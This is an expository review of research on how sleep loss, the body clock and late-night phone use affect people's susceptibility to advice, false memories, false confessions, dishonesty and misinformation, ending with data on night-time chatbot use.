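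Relying on the mediocre adviser may still have been reasonable. Every student knew the advisers' ranks, so the sleep-deprived students did not mistake a poor source for a good one. An adviser who is wrong by 55% is also hardly worse than a student who is wrong by 52%. Häusser and colleagues suggest that taking more advice may have been a deliberate way of coping, but they could not check this because they did not measure the students' confidence.

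The formula ignores direction, so a student who goes from 400 km to 350 km after hearing 500 km also scores 0.5, despite moving away from the advice. If sleepless students simply changed their estimates more erratically, they would seem to take more advice. Erratic changes can't explain why they gained more from the good adviser, but they might explain part of the gap for the mediocre one.

These students saw a number from an absent stranger who had nothing to gain and was not trying to persuade them. Häusser and colleagues predict a larger effect when an adviser is in the room and recommends something, but they did not test this.

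### Changing a belief that others share

*Sleep Deprivation Disrupts the Gatekeeping Role of Confidence in Belief Updating* reports two preregistered studies, with 36 and 49 participants, that tested each person both rested and after 24 hours awake. Participants learned whether their peers agreed with their beliefs and could then change those beliefs. They did so more often when sleep-deprived.

In these studies, sleep loss made people change their beliefs more, whether their peers rejected or shared those beliefs. Suggestibility alone would explain only the changes after peers disagreed, so the paper attributes the effect to a loss of stability. Rested people tend to keep the beliefs they are most confident about, but sleepless people gave up even those more readily.

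The second study included a block in which participants could adjust their confidence but not their beliefs. Their confidence fell further when they were sleepless, especially if it had been high at first. Participants whose confidence fell more also changed their beliefs more often when they were allowed to. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that sleepless people lose the confidence they normally use to decide which beliefs to keep.

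A suggestible person moves towards whatever a persuader recommends. Someone with unstable beliefs is less useful to the persuader, because they might accept a claim at midnight and drop it an hour later.

### Remembering things that did not happen

False information can also influence people by changing what they remember. In Frenda, Patihis and colleagues' *Sleep Deprivation and False Memories of Event Details*, students looked at photographs of two crimes, later read accounts that contradicted some of the details, and then took a memory test. The researchers counted a false memory only if a student chose the wrong detail and said they had seen it in the photographs.

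Some of the 103 students who finished the experiment did all three stages in the morning, after a night of sleep or a night awake. Among them, those who had stayed awake formed more false memories (d = 0.56). Others saw the photographs the evening before, while still rested, and did the last two stages in the morning. For them, the night awake made no significant difference. Sleepless people probably take in events poorly, which leaves a weak memory that false details can overwrite. If so, the woman on the sofa would be easier to mislead about terms she had skimmed a few minutes ago than about a price she agreed to last month.

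The evening comparison is hard to interpret because the rested students slept between the photographs and the false accounts, and sleeping at that point may itself make people easier to mislead. In *Sleep Increases Susceptibility to the Misinformation Effect*, Calvillo, Parong and colleagues (2016) had 177 people witness two events and gave them misleading information either immediately or 12 to 24 hours later. The misleading information distorted memory more when the gap included a night's sleep. The researchers suggest that sleep may preserve the gist of an event but weaken memory for its details, or may help people learn the misleading information.

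This result compares gaps with and without a night in them, rather than tired and rested people, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that sleep protects people. It also suggests another explanation for the evening result. Sleeplessness may have made one group easier to mislead, and sleeping after seeing the photographs may have done the same to the other, so the two effects cancelled out.

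Sleep loss can also cause errors when people try to remember, at least with word lists. People who study "bed", "rest" and "tired" often claim later to have seen "sleep", which was not on the list. Frenda and colleagues describe one experiment in which a night awake after studying such lists increased these errors on a recognition test, and another in which it had no effect when people recalled the words unaided. *Sleep Loss Produces False Memories* reports fewer errors when sleepless participants had caffeine.

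### Signing a false confession

People can also go along with a falsehood without believing it. In *Sleep deprivation and false confessions*, Frenda, Berkowitz and colleagues (2016) repeatedly warned 88 students never to press the Escape key during computer tasks, because this could destroy study data. About a week after the first session, half the students slept in the laboratory and half stayed up all night. In the morning, the researchers gave each student a false statement that they had pressed the key in the first session, and asked them to confirm it by typing their name.

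| Students who signed | Rested (44) | Sleepless (44) |
|---|---|---|
| After one request | 8 (18%) | 22 (50%) |
| After a second request | 17 (39%) | 30 (68%) |

After one request, 22 of the 44 sleepless students signed, compared with 8 of the 44 rested students, so the odds of signing were 4.5 times higher without sleep. Of those who refused, 36% of the sleepless students and 25% of the rested students signed after a second request. Most of the difference therefore came from the first request, although the sleepless students who refused it may have been the most determined in their group.

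Sleep loss had a larger effect on students who thought impulsively, whom the researchers had identified in the first session by their quick, wrong answers to logic puzzles. Students who felt very sleepy were also more likely to sign, whichever group they were in. In the earlier experiment with photographs, feeling sleepy did not predict false memories. Compliance and false memory may therefore have different causes, even though a night awake can increase both.

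Frenda and colleagues suggest that sleep-deprived people are worse at foreseeing consequences and resisting suggestion. The students may also have signed because they wanted to go to bed. Signing took a few seconds, and nobody had told them what would happen if they did. *How sleep and fatigue shape statements in evidence* (2024), a review of sleep and legal testimony, describes the same motive in real interrogations, where exhausted suspects may agree with their questioners to escape.

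A tired person who wants to get an interview over with is also likely to volunteer less information, and Krizan, Miller and Meissner (2021) found some evidence of this in *Sleep and interrogation*. They asked one group to cut its sleep for two nights, and it slept about 4.6 hours a night, compared with 6.9 for a control group. Participants then ticked the offences they had committed on a list that ranged from trespassing to drink-driving, and described the most serious one to an interviewer.

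Both groups admitted to similar offences, but people who were short of sleep gave 7% less information about them (d = 0.32). Across the 118 people in the analysis, those short of sleep gave an average of 4.67 of six key details, such as who was there and when it happened, compared with 5.00 for the others. Those short of sleep also tended to report less motivation to remember, though this difference was not statistically significant.

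The two experiments are compatible if tired people avoid effort, since signing a statement is easier than disputing it, and leaving out a detail is easier than trying to remember it. Together they are evidence against interrogators' old assumption that exhaustion makes people disclose more. Krizan and colleagues cite an analysis of 600 Palestinian former detainees, in which those who reported severe sleep deprivation had made more confessions, true or false. Interrogators who keep people awake probably put pressure on them in other ways too, so sleep loss may not be the cause.

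### Less weight on new evidence

In several experiments, sleep-deprived people gave less weight to new evidence, which suggests that sleep loss does not make people more open to every kind of influence.

These experiments compare people's judgments with Bayes' rule, which specifies how far new evidence should change a belief. Suppose a ball comes from bag A two times in three and from bag B one time in three, and its colour is three times as common in B. The odds start at 2 to 1 for A, and the colour favours B by 3 to 1, so the combined odds are 3 to 2 for B, a probability of 60%. Someone who gives the colour too much weight will put the probability of B above 60%.

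*The Effects of Total Sleep Deprivation on Bayesian Updating* reports that rested participants gave new evidence too much weight when combining it with the starting odds. After sleep deprivation, the same people gave the evidence less weight, which brought them closer to Bayes' rule. Their choices were about as accurate as before. *Sleep restriction alters the integration of multiple information sources in probabilistic decision-making* (2024) describes two further experiments. In the first, people who had slept too little relied less on both the starting odds and the new evidence, while a full night awake made no significant difference. In the second, short sleep reduced reliance on the new evidence, and accuracy again did not fall.

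People who haven't slept can also be slow to learn from their mistakes. In *Feedback Blunting* (2015), 26 people learned by trial and error which items to respond to, and then the rule reversed without warning. The 13 who had been awake for 62 hours adapted very badly. Their skin also responded less to feedback, a sign that the outcomes had less emotional impact on them. *Sleep restriction increases reward sensitivity during sequential updating* (Lim, Bennett and Drummond, 2025) reports that a later study found the same blunting after about 30 hours awake.

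Lim and colleagues tested milder sleep loss. They had 36 adults spend five hours a night in bed for one week and nine hours a night for another. After each week, the participants chose repeatedly between two islands, one that gave a reward 70% of the time and one that did so 30% of the time. The better island changed every so often. After the week of shorter nights, people responded more strongly to rewards and chose more randomly, but they picked the better island about as often as after the week of longer nights.

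More random behaviour after sleep loss could help explain why the results conflict. Erratic choices depend less on everything, including new evidence, so they look like stubbornness in the task with balls and bags but like openness to advice in the flight-distance task. However, randomness should also have made people less accurate, and none of these experiments with short sleep or a single night awake found a significant loss of accuracy in the choices themselves.

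Effort may also matter, because an adviser supplies an answer, whereas people have to work out for themselves what a coloured ball implies. A sleep-deprived person could therefore accept advice readily and be slow to notice when the adviser starts getting things wrong. The experiments on advice and on feedback each support one half of that prediction, but nobody appears to have tested both halves together.

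### One or two hours short of sleep

The woman on the sofa slept five and a half hours last night, perhaps two hours less than she needed. None of the experiments on advice, peer feedback or confession tested people in her position. The closest evidence comes from studies of false information.

Frenda and colleagues asked 193 students whether they had seen video of the plane crash in Pennsylvania on 11 September 2001. No such video exists, but the students read in the questionnaire that it had been widely shown. Of the 28 who reported sleeping five hours or less the night before, 54% said they had seen it, compared with 33% of the others. When an interviewer asked again later in the session, the figures were 21% and 20%. A false memory should have lasted until the interview, so the short sleepers may have answered the questionnaire carelessly. The researchers also did not randomly assign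 how long the students slept.

Lo, Chong and colleagues (2016), in *Sleep deprivation increases formation of false memory*, assigned sleep at random and compared two amounts of sleep loss. Their first experiment used the same crime photographs with 58 young adults. Those who stayed up all night gave many more answers that matched the false accounts than a control group did (d = 0.99). Spending five hours a night in bed for a week had about half the effect (d = 0.53). This was not statistically significant, but a comparison of 40 people would usually miss an effect of that size. In a second experiment, with 54 adolescents, a week of five-hour nights had a similar effect (d = 0.58) that was only just significant.

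On Frenda and colleagues' stricter test, none of these groups was significantly more likely than its control group to claim that the false details had been in the photographs. Short sleep may therefore have made people more willing to give the wrong answer without changing what they thought they had seen.

A rough calculation suggests that a single short night might have little effect on how far people follow advice. Rested students in the flight-distance experiment slept for 6.6 hours, so those who stayed up lost about that much sleep. When the mediocre adviser's figure was 100 km away from their own, the sleep-deprived students moved about 12 km further towards it than rested students did. If the effect is proportional to the sleep lost, losing two hours would move them less than 4 km further, with a d of about 0.24. Researchers would need roughly 550 people to have an 80% chance of detecting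 this effect, nearly six times as many as Häusser and colleagues tested.

The effect may not be proportional to the sleep lost. People might make up for a small loss by trying harder, so losing two hours could have less effect than this estimate suggests. Repeated short nights could have more. After a week of five-hour nights, the young adults in Lo and colleagues' study felt about as sleepy as those who had just spent a whole night awake. If the woman sleeps five and a half hours every weeknight, she is more like them than like someone who has had one bad night.

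Researchers have not established a threshold for sleep loss. Neuroscience News' *Exhaustion Loophole* reports that Krizan and two colleagues proposed levels of sleep loss at which courts should be wary of a statement. The lowest is 24 hours awake, or two nights in a row with only four hours of sleep. The woman has lost much less sleep than that, but accepting an offer on a phone also takes far less pressure than confessing.

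Her offer arrived at 1 a.m., whereas Häusser, Frenda, Krizan, Lo and their colleagues all tested people's responses in the morning or afternoon, when the body clock promotes wakefulness.

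## Time of day and the body clock

Testing people at 1 a.m. would not have settled the matter, because people's circadian phase, how long they have been awake, and which kinds of people are up all tend to vary with the hour.

Researchers can partly separate the effect of the body clock's phase from that of time awake by keeping volunteers up for more than a day in unchanging conditions. *Time of Day and Sleep Deprivation Effects on Risky Decision Making* reports that volunteers' alertness held steady for about 16 hours, fell during their usual night and was worst just after their usual waking time. It then improved into the afternoon, although they still had not slept. The body clock probably caused this recovery, since more time awake would not make them more alert. But they were still less alert than at the same hour and about the same clock phase a day earlier, probably because they had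 lost sleep. If the woman on the sofa follows this pattern, her alertness began to fall about two hours ago.

### Who is awake

Acceptance rates can also differ between day and night when no individual user's behavior changes. Suppose an app's cautious users accept 10% of offers and its eager users accept 30%, whatever the hour. If most of the cautious users go to bed early, eager users make up more of the late-night audience, and the overall acceptance rate rises.

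| Hour | Cautious users | Eager users | Offers accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 p.m. | 900 | 100 | 120 of 1,000 | 12% |
| 1 a.m. | 100 | 100 | 40 of 200 | 20% |

The app's records would show a much higher acceptance rate at night, even though every user is as resistant at 1 a.m. as at 1 p.m. The same problem can also hide a real effect. If the people who stay up were unusually wary, they could become less resistant at night without the average showing it.

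On real platforms, different kinds of users are active at different hours. On the Chinese microblogging site Weibo, introverts prefer to post between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., while extroverts are most active from 7 p.m. to 1 a.m., according to *Extroverts Tweet Differently from Introverts in Weibo* (2017).

A very large sample doesn't solve this problem. *Implicit associations have a circadian rhythm* reports a clear daily pattern in over a million results from the Implicit Association Test, which infers bias from how quickly people pair social groups with good and bad words. *Time-of-day effects in implicit racial in-group preferences are likely selection effects* (Schofield, 2016) reports a similar pattern among 1.28 million US adults who took the race version online. Their bias towards their own group was highest at about 9 p.m.

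Schofield then tested whether the pattern behaved like a body clock. If it did, the peak should have come earlier in older people and during daylight saving time, and probably in women. The peak did come earlier in women, but daylight saving made no difference, and the peak came more than an hour earlier at age 18 than at 40, the reverse of the prediction. The hour also explained about seven times as much of the variation in participants' ages as in their bias (0.55% against 0.08%), which means that people of different ages take the test at different hours. Schofield concludes that the pattern probably reflects who takes the test at each hour, though the body clock may still play a part.

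### Morning people and evening people

A better design tests morning and evening people both early and late in the day. At 7 p.m. a morning person is past their best and has been awake for perhaps twelve hours. At 9 a.m. an evening person has not yet reached their best, but may have been awake for only an hour, possibly after too little sleep. If each group does worse at the time of day that suits it less, neither the hour nor the time awake can fully explain the result.

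*Stereotypes as Judgmental Heuristics* (Bodenhausen, 1990) used this approach to study prejudice. In one study, participants judged how likely other people were to have certain characteristics. In another, they judged whether students accused of misbehaviour were guilty. Morning people relied on stereotypes much more in the evening, and evening people in the morning. Relying on stereotypes takes less thought, so the elaboration likelihood model would predict this if people are less able or willing to think at their bad time of day.

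Persuasion experiments have produced a similar result. *Thoughtful days and valenced nights* cites work by Martin and Marrington from 2005 as evidence that people put more mental effort into tasks at their better times. *Morningness-eveningness orientation and attitude change* (Martin and Martin, 2013) reports an experiment in which 220 people read a message against voluntary euthanasia, a view they did not share, at 9 a.m. or 7 p.m. Strong arguments changed people's attitudes more than weak ones did when they read the message at their best time of day, but the quality of the arguments made no reliable difference when they read it at their worst.

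People off their peak were therefore not easier to persuade in general. Their attitudes changed less than those of people at their peak, who had more thoughts that agreed with the message. This resembles the effect of heavy distraction, which also removes the advantage of strong arguments. But the experiment was too small to show that off-peak readers ignored argument quality altogether. If the groups were equal in size, about 55 people read each message at an off-peak time, and a comparison of that size would fail to detect an effect of d = 0.4 nearly half the time.

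These results leave open whether off-peak readers rely on cues instead. *Is there an optimal time for persuading older adults?*, a blog post that quotes a study's abstract, describes a more direct test. Most people over 60 do demanding tasks better in the morning. Their attitudes were influenced more by how well an advertisement's picture related to its subject in the afternoon, and more by something harder to process in the morning. An app targeting users at their worst time of day would do better with an appealing picture than with a good argument.

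### Honesty in the morning and afternoon

The theory of ego depletion implies that an ordinary day wears down self-control, even in someone who slept well. Kouchaki and Smith (2014), in *The Morning Morality Effect*, tested this by giving people chances to cheat for small sums of money. In two experiments, participants reported which side of a square had more dots, and earned ten times as much for answering "right" as for answering "left", whether or not the answer was correct. In the others, they could send a partner a false message or claim to have solved unsolvable number puzzles.

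| Measure of cheating | People | Who chose the time | Morning | Afternoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False reports about dots, out of 34 | 62 | Participants | 20.1 | 24.3 |
| Same, second experiment | 62 | Participants | 15.7 | 19.9 |
| Sent the false message | 102 | Researchers, at random | 43% | 65% |
| Unsolvable puzzles "solved", out of 10 | 48 | Researchers, at random | 2.6 | 4.5 |

The first two experiments can't rule out that less honest students sign up for later sessions, as Kouchaki and Smith acknowledge. The other two are better because the researchers assigned each participant a time, but 21% and 29% of participants then dropped out. The people who turn up for an online task at 8 a.m. may differ from those who turn up at 3 p.m., so differences in who is awake could still have affected the results.

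In *The morality of larks and owls*, Gunia, Barnes and Sah (2014) replied that Kouchaki and Smith had considered time awake but not the body clock. If the clock matters too, evening people should not simply become less honest as the day goes on. In their first experiment, according to Fox News' *Morning person?*, 48 business students did maths problems for money and reported their own scores. Herbert's *Virtuous Rhythms* reports that morning people cheated more in the evening, and evening people tended to cheat more in the morning.

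Attempts to repeat these results have mostly been disappointing. In *Molecular insights into chronotype and time-of-day effects on decision-making*, Ingram, Ay and colleagues (2016) gave the number puzzles to 72 students classified by questionnaire as morning or evening people. Cheating was somewhat more common later in the day (p = 0.08), but whether the hour suited the student's chronotype made no significant difference. The team also reclassified students by the activity of two clock genes in their hair follicles. By this definition, morning people cheated three times as much in the evening as in the morning, and evening people tended to do the reverse. But only 24 students were reclassified, eight of them as evening people, and the same definition produced no such pattern on a test of risk-taking, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

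Jiang, Gong and colleagues ran larger experiments in China for *No effect of time of day on dishonest behavior* (2021). Cheating was more common in the afternoon among 315 students (p = 0.046), but tended to be more common in the morning among 559 male criminals (p = 0.052). The team then combined 32 samples, covering 6,792 people, and found an average effect of 0.056 on a scale almost identical to d, with a 95% interval from −0.025 to 0.136. By comparison, Kouchaki and Smith's four results correspond to a d of roughly 0.5 to 0.8.

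On average, then, honesty either doesn't decline from morning to afternoon or declines too little to matter. An average near zero is also compatible with the chronotype theory, because if morning people become less honest during the day and evening people become more honest, a mixed sample would show little change. Testing that theory properly would take an experiment like Martin and Martin's with many more people.

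### Misinformation by the hour

None of these experiments took place late at night, but social media records cover all 24 hours. In *Early morning hour and evening usage habits increase misinformation-spread*, Stockinger, Gallotti and Hausladen (2024) analysed Italian Twitter posts about Covid-19 from January 2020 to August 2022. About a million of the posts linked to websites that experts had rated for reliability. The researchers counted a link as "potentially disinformative" if it led to a site known for political bias, fabricated news or conspiracy theories and junk science.

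The researchers sorted frequent users into three groups by when they usually posted, and put people with fewer than 240 posts into a fourth. They then compared day with night in three ways. The first used clock time, with night running from 6:45 p.m. to 6:30 a.m. The second used sunrise and sunset, and gave the same overall pattern as the first. The third treated each group's 16 busiest consecutive hours as its waking day.

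| Group | Busiest time | Disinformative share highest | Share at night by the clock | Share outside usual waking hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 9:30 a.m. | 9:45 p.m. | No clear difference | Lower |
| Intermediate | Around noon | 3:15 to 4:15 a.m. | Higher | Lower |
| Evening | 11:15 p.m. | 3:15 to 4:15 a.m. | Higher | Lower |
| Infrequent | No strong peak | 3:15 to 4:15 a.m. | Higher | Higher |

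The share of misinformation is higher at night, but in all three groups of frequent users it fell outside their usual waking hours. That is the opposite of what we would expect if being up past one's bedtime made people careless. The evening group's usual day lasted until 5:30 a.m., so its peak came before its normal bedtime. Infrequent posters are the exception, but Stockinger and colleagues point out that this group mixes people with different habits. Those who resemble the evening group may write most of the posts this group makes in the small hours, as in the invented table.

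The evening group also shared a higher proportion of disinformative links than the others at every hour, between 27% and 37%. This suggests a lasting difference between users that sorting them by habit can reveal. The data can't show why the share varies within a group. News organisations post less at night, so the share can rise without anyone posting more disinformative links. For example, if a group posts 27 disinformative links and 73 reliable ones, removing 27 of the reliable ones raises the share from 27% to 37%. The number of disinformative posts rose and fell roughly in line with posting overall.

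Stockinger and colleagues also didn't measure anyone's sleep or body clock. They inferred waking hours from a whole group's posts, and some groups posted very little in the early morning. A person may also share a biased article because they agree with it, however alert they are. The researchers suggest that, at the riskiest hours, platforms could make it harder to share posts without thinking. That might be worth trying, but the study is poor evidence that a given user is easier to mislead at 3 a.m. than in the afternoon.

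### The Mind After Midnight hypothesis

Tubbs, Fernandez and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Mind After Midnight* that the brain is tuned for sleep during the biological night, so being awake then affects mood and judgement. They propose that mood is at its most negative, which draws attention to whatever is upsetting. Risky rewards seem more attractive in anticipation, and the prefrontal cortex, which supports planning and restraint, is less effective at countering these effects. The hypothesis predicts more impulsive and harmful behaviour, such as drug use, overeating, violence and suicide, especially in people who are also short of sleep.

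Most suicides in the United States happen in the daytime, when more people are awake. After adjusting for how many people are awake at each hour, researchers found that the risk of suicide was three times as high between midnight and 6 a.m. as at other times, and more than four times the daily average at 2 a.m. At a supervised drug-use centre, the risk of an opioid overdose was 4.7 times as high at night.

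This adjustment accounts for how many people are awake, but not for who they are. The acceptance rates in the invented table also account for the number of users and are still misleading. Someone awake at 3 a.m. is more likely than most to have insomnia, be drunk or be in distress, and Tubbs and colleagues acknowledge that the reasons for being awake can contribute to harmful behaviour. They also acknowledge that many of the laboratory studies they cite on planning and restraint tested people in the daytime, after a sleepless night. They think every part of the hypothesis still needs testing.

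Studies that compare the same people by day and by night are more informative, but the few results so far are modest. Kakoschke and colleagues found that participants were less patient at 4 a.m., as the hypothesis predicts, but no worse at holding back a response. *Moral decision-making at night and the impact of night work* reports slightly lower scores on a test of moral reasoning during night work than by day. Lost sleep, rather than the body clock, could explain the differences in both studies.

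*Suicidal Ideation, Cognitive Control, and Sleep in Veterans*, a pilot study of 32 people in residential treatment, examined the proposed mechanism. Veterans who spent more of the night awake had stronger suicidal thoughts the next afternoon and evening. But they did not report significantly more impulsive behaviour or poorer self-control the morning after, and impulsiveness accounted for only about 7% of the link. The sample was small, and the researchers asked about self-control in the morning, whereas the hypothesis is mainly about what happens during the night.

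A stronger test would have people awake at night without having lost sleep. Mass General Research Institute's *Researchers Call for New Studies to Learn How Our Brains Change* suggests shifting volunteers' sleep schedules beforehand. Another project, described in University of Arizona's *New $3.8M NIH grant funds research on 'mind after midnight'*, will test the same people twice at 2 a.m., once after they have stayed up and once after they have been woken. Because the person and the hour stay the same, comparing the two tests can show how much time awake matters, though grogginess on waking may affect the result. Measuring the body clock's own effect would also require testing those people during the day.

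The hypothesis is about the biological night, which may not have begun for the woman on the sofa if she usually goes to bed at two. It does apply to her if her usual bedtime is ten, but its evidence is about impulsive acts, so it is more relevant to her scrolling than to whether a message could change her mind.

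## Late-night use and trouble stopping

The woman on the sofa's forty minutes of scrolling were both compulsive use, which here means use beyond what a person intended, and bedtime procrastination. *The effect of a 14-day digital nudge-based sleep hygiene intervention*, by Chen, Cheng and colleagues, follows a 2014 paper by Kroese and others in defining bedtime procrastination as voluntarily delaying going to bed, without outside reasons, while knowing that the delay will do harm. Either can happen without the other. An office worker who loses half an hour to videos after lunch has used her phone compulsively without delaying her bedtime, and a man who stays up rearranging his bookshelves procrastinates without a phone.

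Late-night use isn't evidence that someone has trouble stopping. A parent whose children fall asleep at ten, or a nurse home from a late shift, may have no other free time and may have decided hours earlier to spend some of it watching videos. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Adolescents average 50 minutes of smartphone use during school nights* (2026) describes phone records from 657 US adolescents, who averaged 50.1 minutes of use between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. on school nights, most of it on social media. The records don't show when the teenagers had meant to stop.

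### TikTok and bedtime

*TikTok use versus TikTok self-control failure* (Miedzobrodzka, Du and van Koningsbruggen, 2024) distinguishes how much time people spend on TikTok from self-control failure, which means using it when it conflicts with their other goals or tasks. The researchers studied 249 adolescents and 222 university students during the Covid-19 lockdown. They expected self-control failure to be more strongly linked than time spent to poor well-being, poor academic performance, poor sleep quality and bedtime procrastination. Bedtime procrastination was the only outcome for which this held in both samples.

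The result supports defining compulsive use by people's intentions rather than their hours of use. But late-night TikTok conflicts with the goal of going to bed, among others, so a student who watches videos instead of sleeping may score highly on both measures for the same behaviour. Miedzobrodzka and colleagues suggest that bedtime procrastination may be a more immediate outcome than the others, which may be another way of describing this overlap.

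The cause of the correlation is also unclear. TikTok may keep students up, or students who dread the next day may put off going to bed and open TikTok to fill the time. Impulsive students may both use TikTok more and stay up later.

### Planned minutes and actual minutes

Researchers can measure compulsive use more directly by comparing what people planned with what they did. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran an experiment with about 2,000 US adults in 2020, published it in 2022 and summarise it in *Digital addiction* (2026). Some participants could set daily time limits on apps such as Facebook and Instagram. A limit took effect the next day and blocked the app once the time ran out, so people were planning ahead rather than resisting an immediate temptation.

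Access to the limits cut social media use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to the results and estimate that people would use social media for 48 minutes less a day (31%) if they had no self-control problems. The estimated reduction was under 10 minutes for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%.

These are daily totals, so they can't show whether the gap widens at night. Recording when people hit their limits wouldn't help much either. Someone with a 60-minute daily limit who scrolls for five minutes in every hour from 8 a.m. will reach it at 8 p.m., even if her self-control is the same all day.

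To measure the gap by hour, researchers need a plan for each session. Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025) reports a randomised experiment that collected such plans from some of its 269 participants, who were 13 to 17 years old. After two weeks of ordinary use, an app on their phones intervened for four weeks in one of three ways:

- The planning group had to state how many minutes they intended to spend each time they opened a social media app, and got reminders if they ran over.
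- The waiting group had to wait six seconds before each app opened.
- The reflection group had to think about their reasons and feelings at every fifth opening.

Planning cut daily use by 31% and waiting cut it by 36%, while reflection barely changed it. The planning group's reductions were almost the same in school hours (40%), in the afternoon (39%) and between 6 p.m. and midnight (39%). This is indirect evidence that these teenagers didn't overrun their intentions much more in the evening, because planning might then have cut evening use by a larger percentage. But teenagers with less self-control in the evening might also ignore more of the reminders, which would hide a larger gap between intended and actual use.

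Comparing each teenager's overruns at 4 p.m. and 11 p.m. would be more direct, but it would still have to allow for interruptions. Teenagers may overrun more in bed partly because nobody is there to interrupt them, whereas a session before a lesson ends when the teacher arrives.

Gambling accounts could support a similar comparison. Allcott and colleagues note that the main US psychiatric manual recognises gambling disorder, but not social media addiction, as an addiction. Banks and betting companies record the time of each payment, but a bet at 2 a.m. is as ambiguous as any other late use. A customer who sets a spending limit in the afternoon and tries to raise it at 2 a.m., however, is departing from an earlier plan. Comparing the times of each customer's requests to raise a limit would therefore reveal more about self-control than comparing the times of their bets.

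### Does late use feed itself?

Late use could also be part of a loop in which the woman's scrolling shortens her sleep, short sleep weakens her self-control the next day, and weaker self-control leads to more scrolling that night. For the loop to occur, each step has to hold within one person from one day to the next, which few studies have examined.

*Beyond screentime* (2024) reports a study that tracked 75 students' phone use and measured their sleep for a week. The findings did not support the view that evening phone use harms sleep. Earlier studies often found a small relationship between the two, but most compared heavy users with light users, and the relationship may arise because people who can't sleep pick up their phones. A week of data from 75 students could still miss a small effect.

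The paper also cites diary studies, including one by Lanaj, Johnson and Barnes (2014), in which using a phone for work in the evening led to later bedtimes and worse sleep. In the paper's own results, students who made more use of work-related apps also reported worse sleep. But answering a manager's email at 11 p.m. is closer to a duty than to a failure of self-control, so these studies offer little evidence about scrolling.

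Trials that restrict phone use before bed can test cause and effect, but their results conflict. *Effect of restricting bedtime mobile phone use on sleep, arousal, mood* (He, Tu and colleagues, 2020) reports one trial and describes two others, by Harris and colleagues and by Bartel and colleagues.

| Trial | People | Restriction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris and colleagues | High-school athletes | No electronic media after 10 p.m. for four weeks | No improvement in sleep habits, mood or cognitive performance |
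| Bartel and colleagues | 63 adolescents | No phone in the hour before bed for one week | Lights out 17 minutes earlier and 21 minutes more sleep |
| He and colleagues | 38 students | No phone in the half hour before bed for four weeks | Fell asleep about 12 minutes sooner and slept about 18 minutes longer |

He and colleagues recruited students who slept badly and habitually used their phones for more than half an hour at bedtime, so they had more to gain than most people. The researchers locked most of the phones and rang every night to check that the phones were off. The control group got no instructions, and all the students kept their own sleep diaries, so some of the improvement may reflect what the students thought the researchers wanted.

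In Bartel's trial, the adolescents put their phones away 80 minutes earlier but slept only 21 minutes longer. At that rate, the woman's forty minutes of scrolling would have shortened her sleep by about ten minutes. Garcia Pires and Serdarevic (2025) report in *Sleep and mobile phone use habits* that only 26% of the adolescents adopted the online sleep diary used in the trial, so the gain may not apply to less willing people. In the Danish experiment, the interventions gave teenagers nearly 16 more minutes without phone interruptions at night, but the teenagers didn't necessarily sleep during that time.

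The second step, from short sleep to weaker self-control, has little support at realistic amounts of sleep loss. In an experiment by Kakoschke et al., a week of short nights made no measurable difference to self-control. He et al. report better working memory in students who gave up their phones, but these students' accuracy did not improve significantly more than the control group's.

Chen and colleagues found a more encouraging result among 233 students in Singapore. They randomly assigned some students to receive a sleep task each day for two weeks, such as creating a calming bedtime routine, and put the rest on a waiting list. Afterwards, the first group reported less bedtime procrastination (d = 0.55) and better self-control (d = 0.38) than the second. However, the students rated themselves and knew they had completed a sleep challenge. The researchers also measured both outcomes at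 the same time, so better self-control may have led to earlier bedtimes rather than the reverse.

*Predicting adherence to fully-automated, chatbot-delivered digital cognitive behavioral therapy for insomnia* provides a rare day-to-day record of chatbot use and sleep. People used the chatbot more the day after they took longer to fall asleep or spent longer awake during the night. But the chatbot treats insomnia, so using it after a bad night is sensible and not a sign of weak self-control. Using it in the two hours before bed was not associated with poor sleep that night.

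Even if every step is real, the loop may fade quickly. Suppose a change of one standard deviation at each step produces a change of 0.3 standard deviations at the next. An evening of use one standard deviation above normal would then raise the next evening's use by 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.03 standard deviations, which is too little to notice among a week's ordinary variation. A tired person could also break the loop by going to bed early. A single late night is therefore unlikely to start a lasting cycle, though weeks of short sleep might have a stronger effect.

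### Chatbots at night

*ShareChat* (2025), a collection of conversations that users chose to share, shows that activity on ChatGPT and Grok is lowest between 2 and 6 a.m. local time. However, users may have kept their most personal conversations private.

Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, avoided some of that selection by asking 766 people in the US, UK and Canada to donate their histories. People who reported at least moderate depressive symptoms had 14.2% of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., compared with 9.7% for the rest. Those six hours are a quarter of the day, so both groups used ChatGPT less per hour at night than during the rest of the day. In a history of 240 conversations, which is close to the average, these percentages correspond to about 34 and 23 late conversations.

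Sehgal and colleagues can't say why the first group was more active at night. They suggest insomnia, anxious rumination and loneliness, but also caring duties, shift work and different routines. Only some of these explanations would mean that people had trouble stopping.

Young people's use was low on average but very uneven. Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth*, analysed device data from 6,488 US children and teenagers between September 2024 and April 2025. They found that 12.5% had ever used an AI app between 10 p.m. and 4 a.m. Those who used AI apps at all averaged 2.37 minutes a day, including 0.56 minutes in those hours, although the heaviest night-time user averaged 84 minutes. For most apps the researchers counted only active typing, so they will have missed time spent reading replies.

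The topics people discuss also change with the hour. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot and found that religion and philosophy rose in the ranking of topics during the night. The ranking doesn't measure the amount of use, so philosophy could rise just because fewer people are asking about spreadsheets.

People may use chatbots that offer emotional support more at night than during the day. In a small study of one such chatbot for students, *Supporting Student Mental Health With the Safespace Generative AI Chatbot*, users averaged 17.5 interactions between 10 p.m. and 9 a.m. and 4.6 during the rest of the day. The daytime figure is unreliable because one of its time slots had only one user. Students may also use such a chatbot at night because their friends are asleep.

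Surveys also include claims about harm that can't be checked with these logs. In a 2026 survey by the company Amerisleep, reported by ConsumerAffairs, 127 people who regularly used chatbots before bed said they took 34 minutes to fall asleep, compared with 22 minutes for people who limited their screen time. But people who already sleep poorly may be more likely to start using chatbots before bed.

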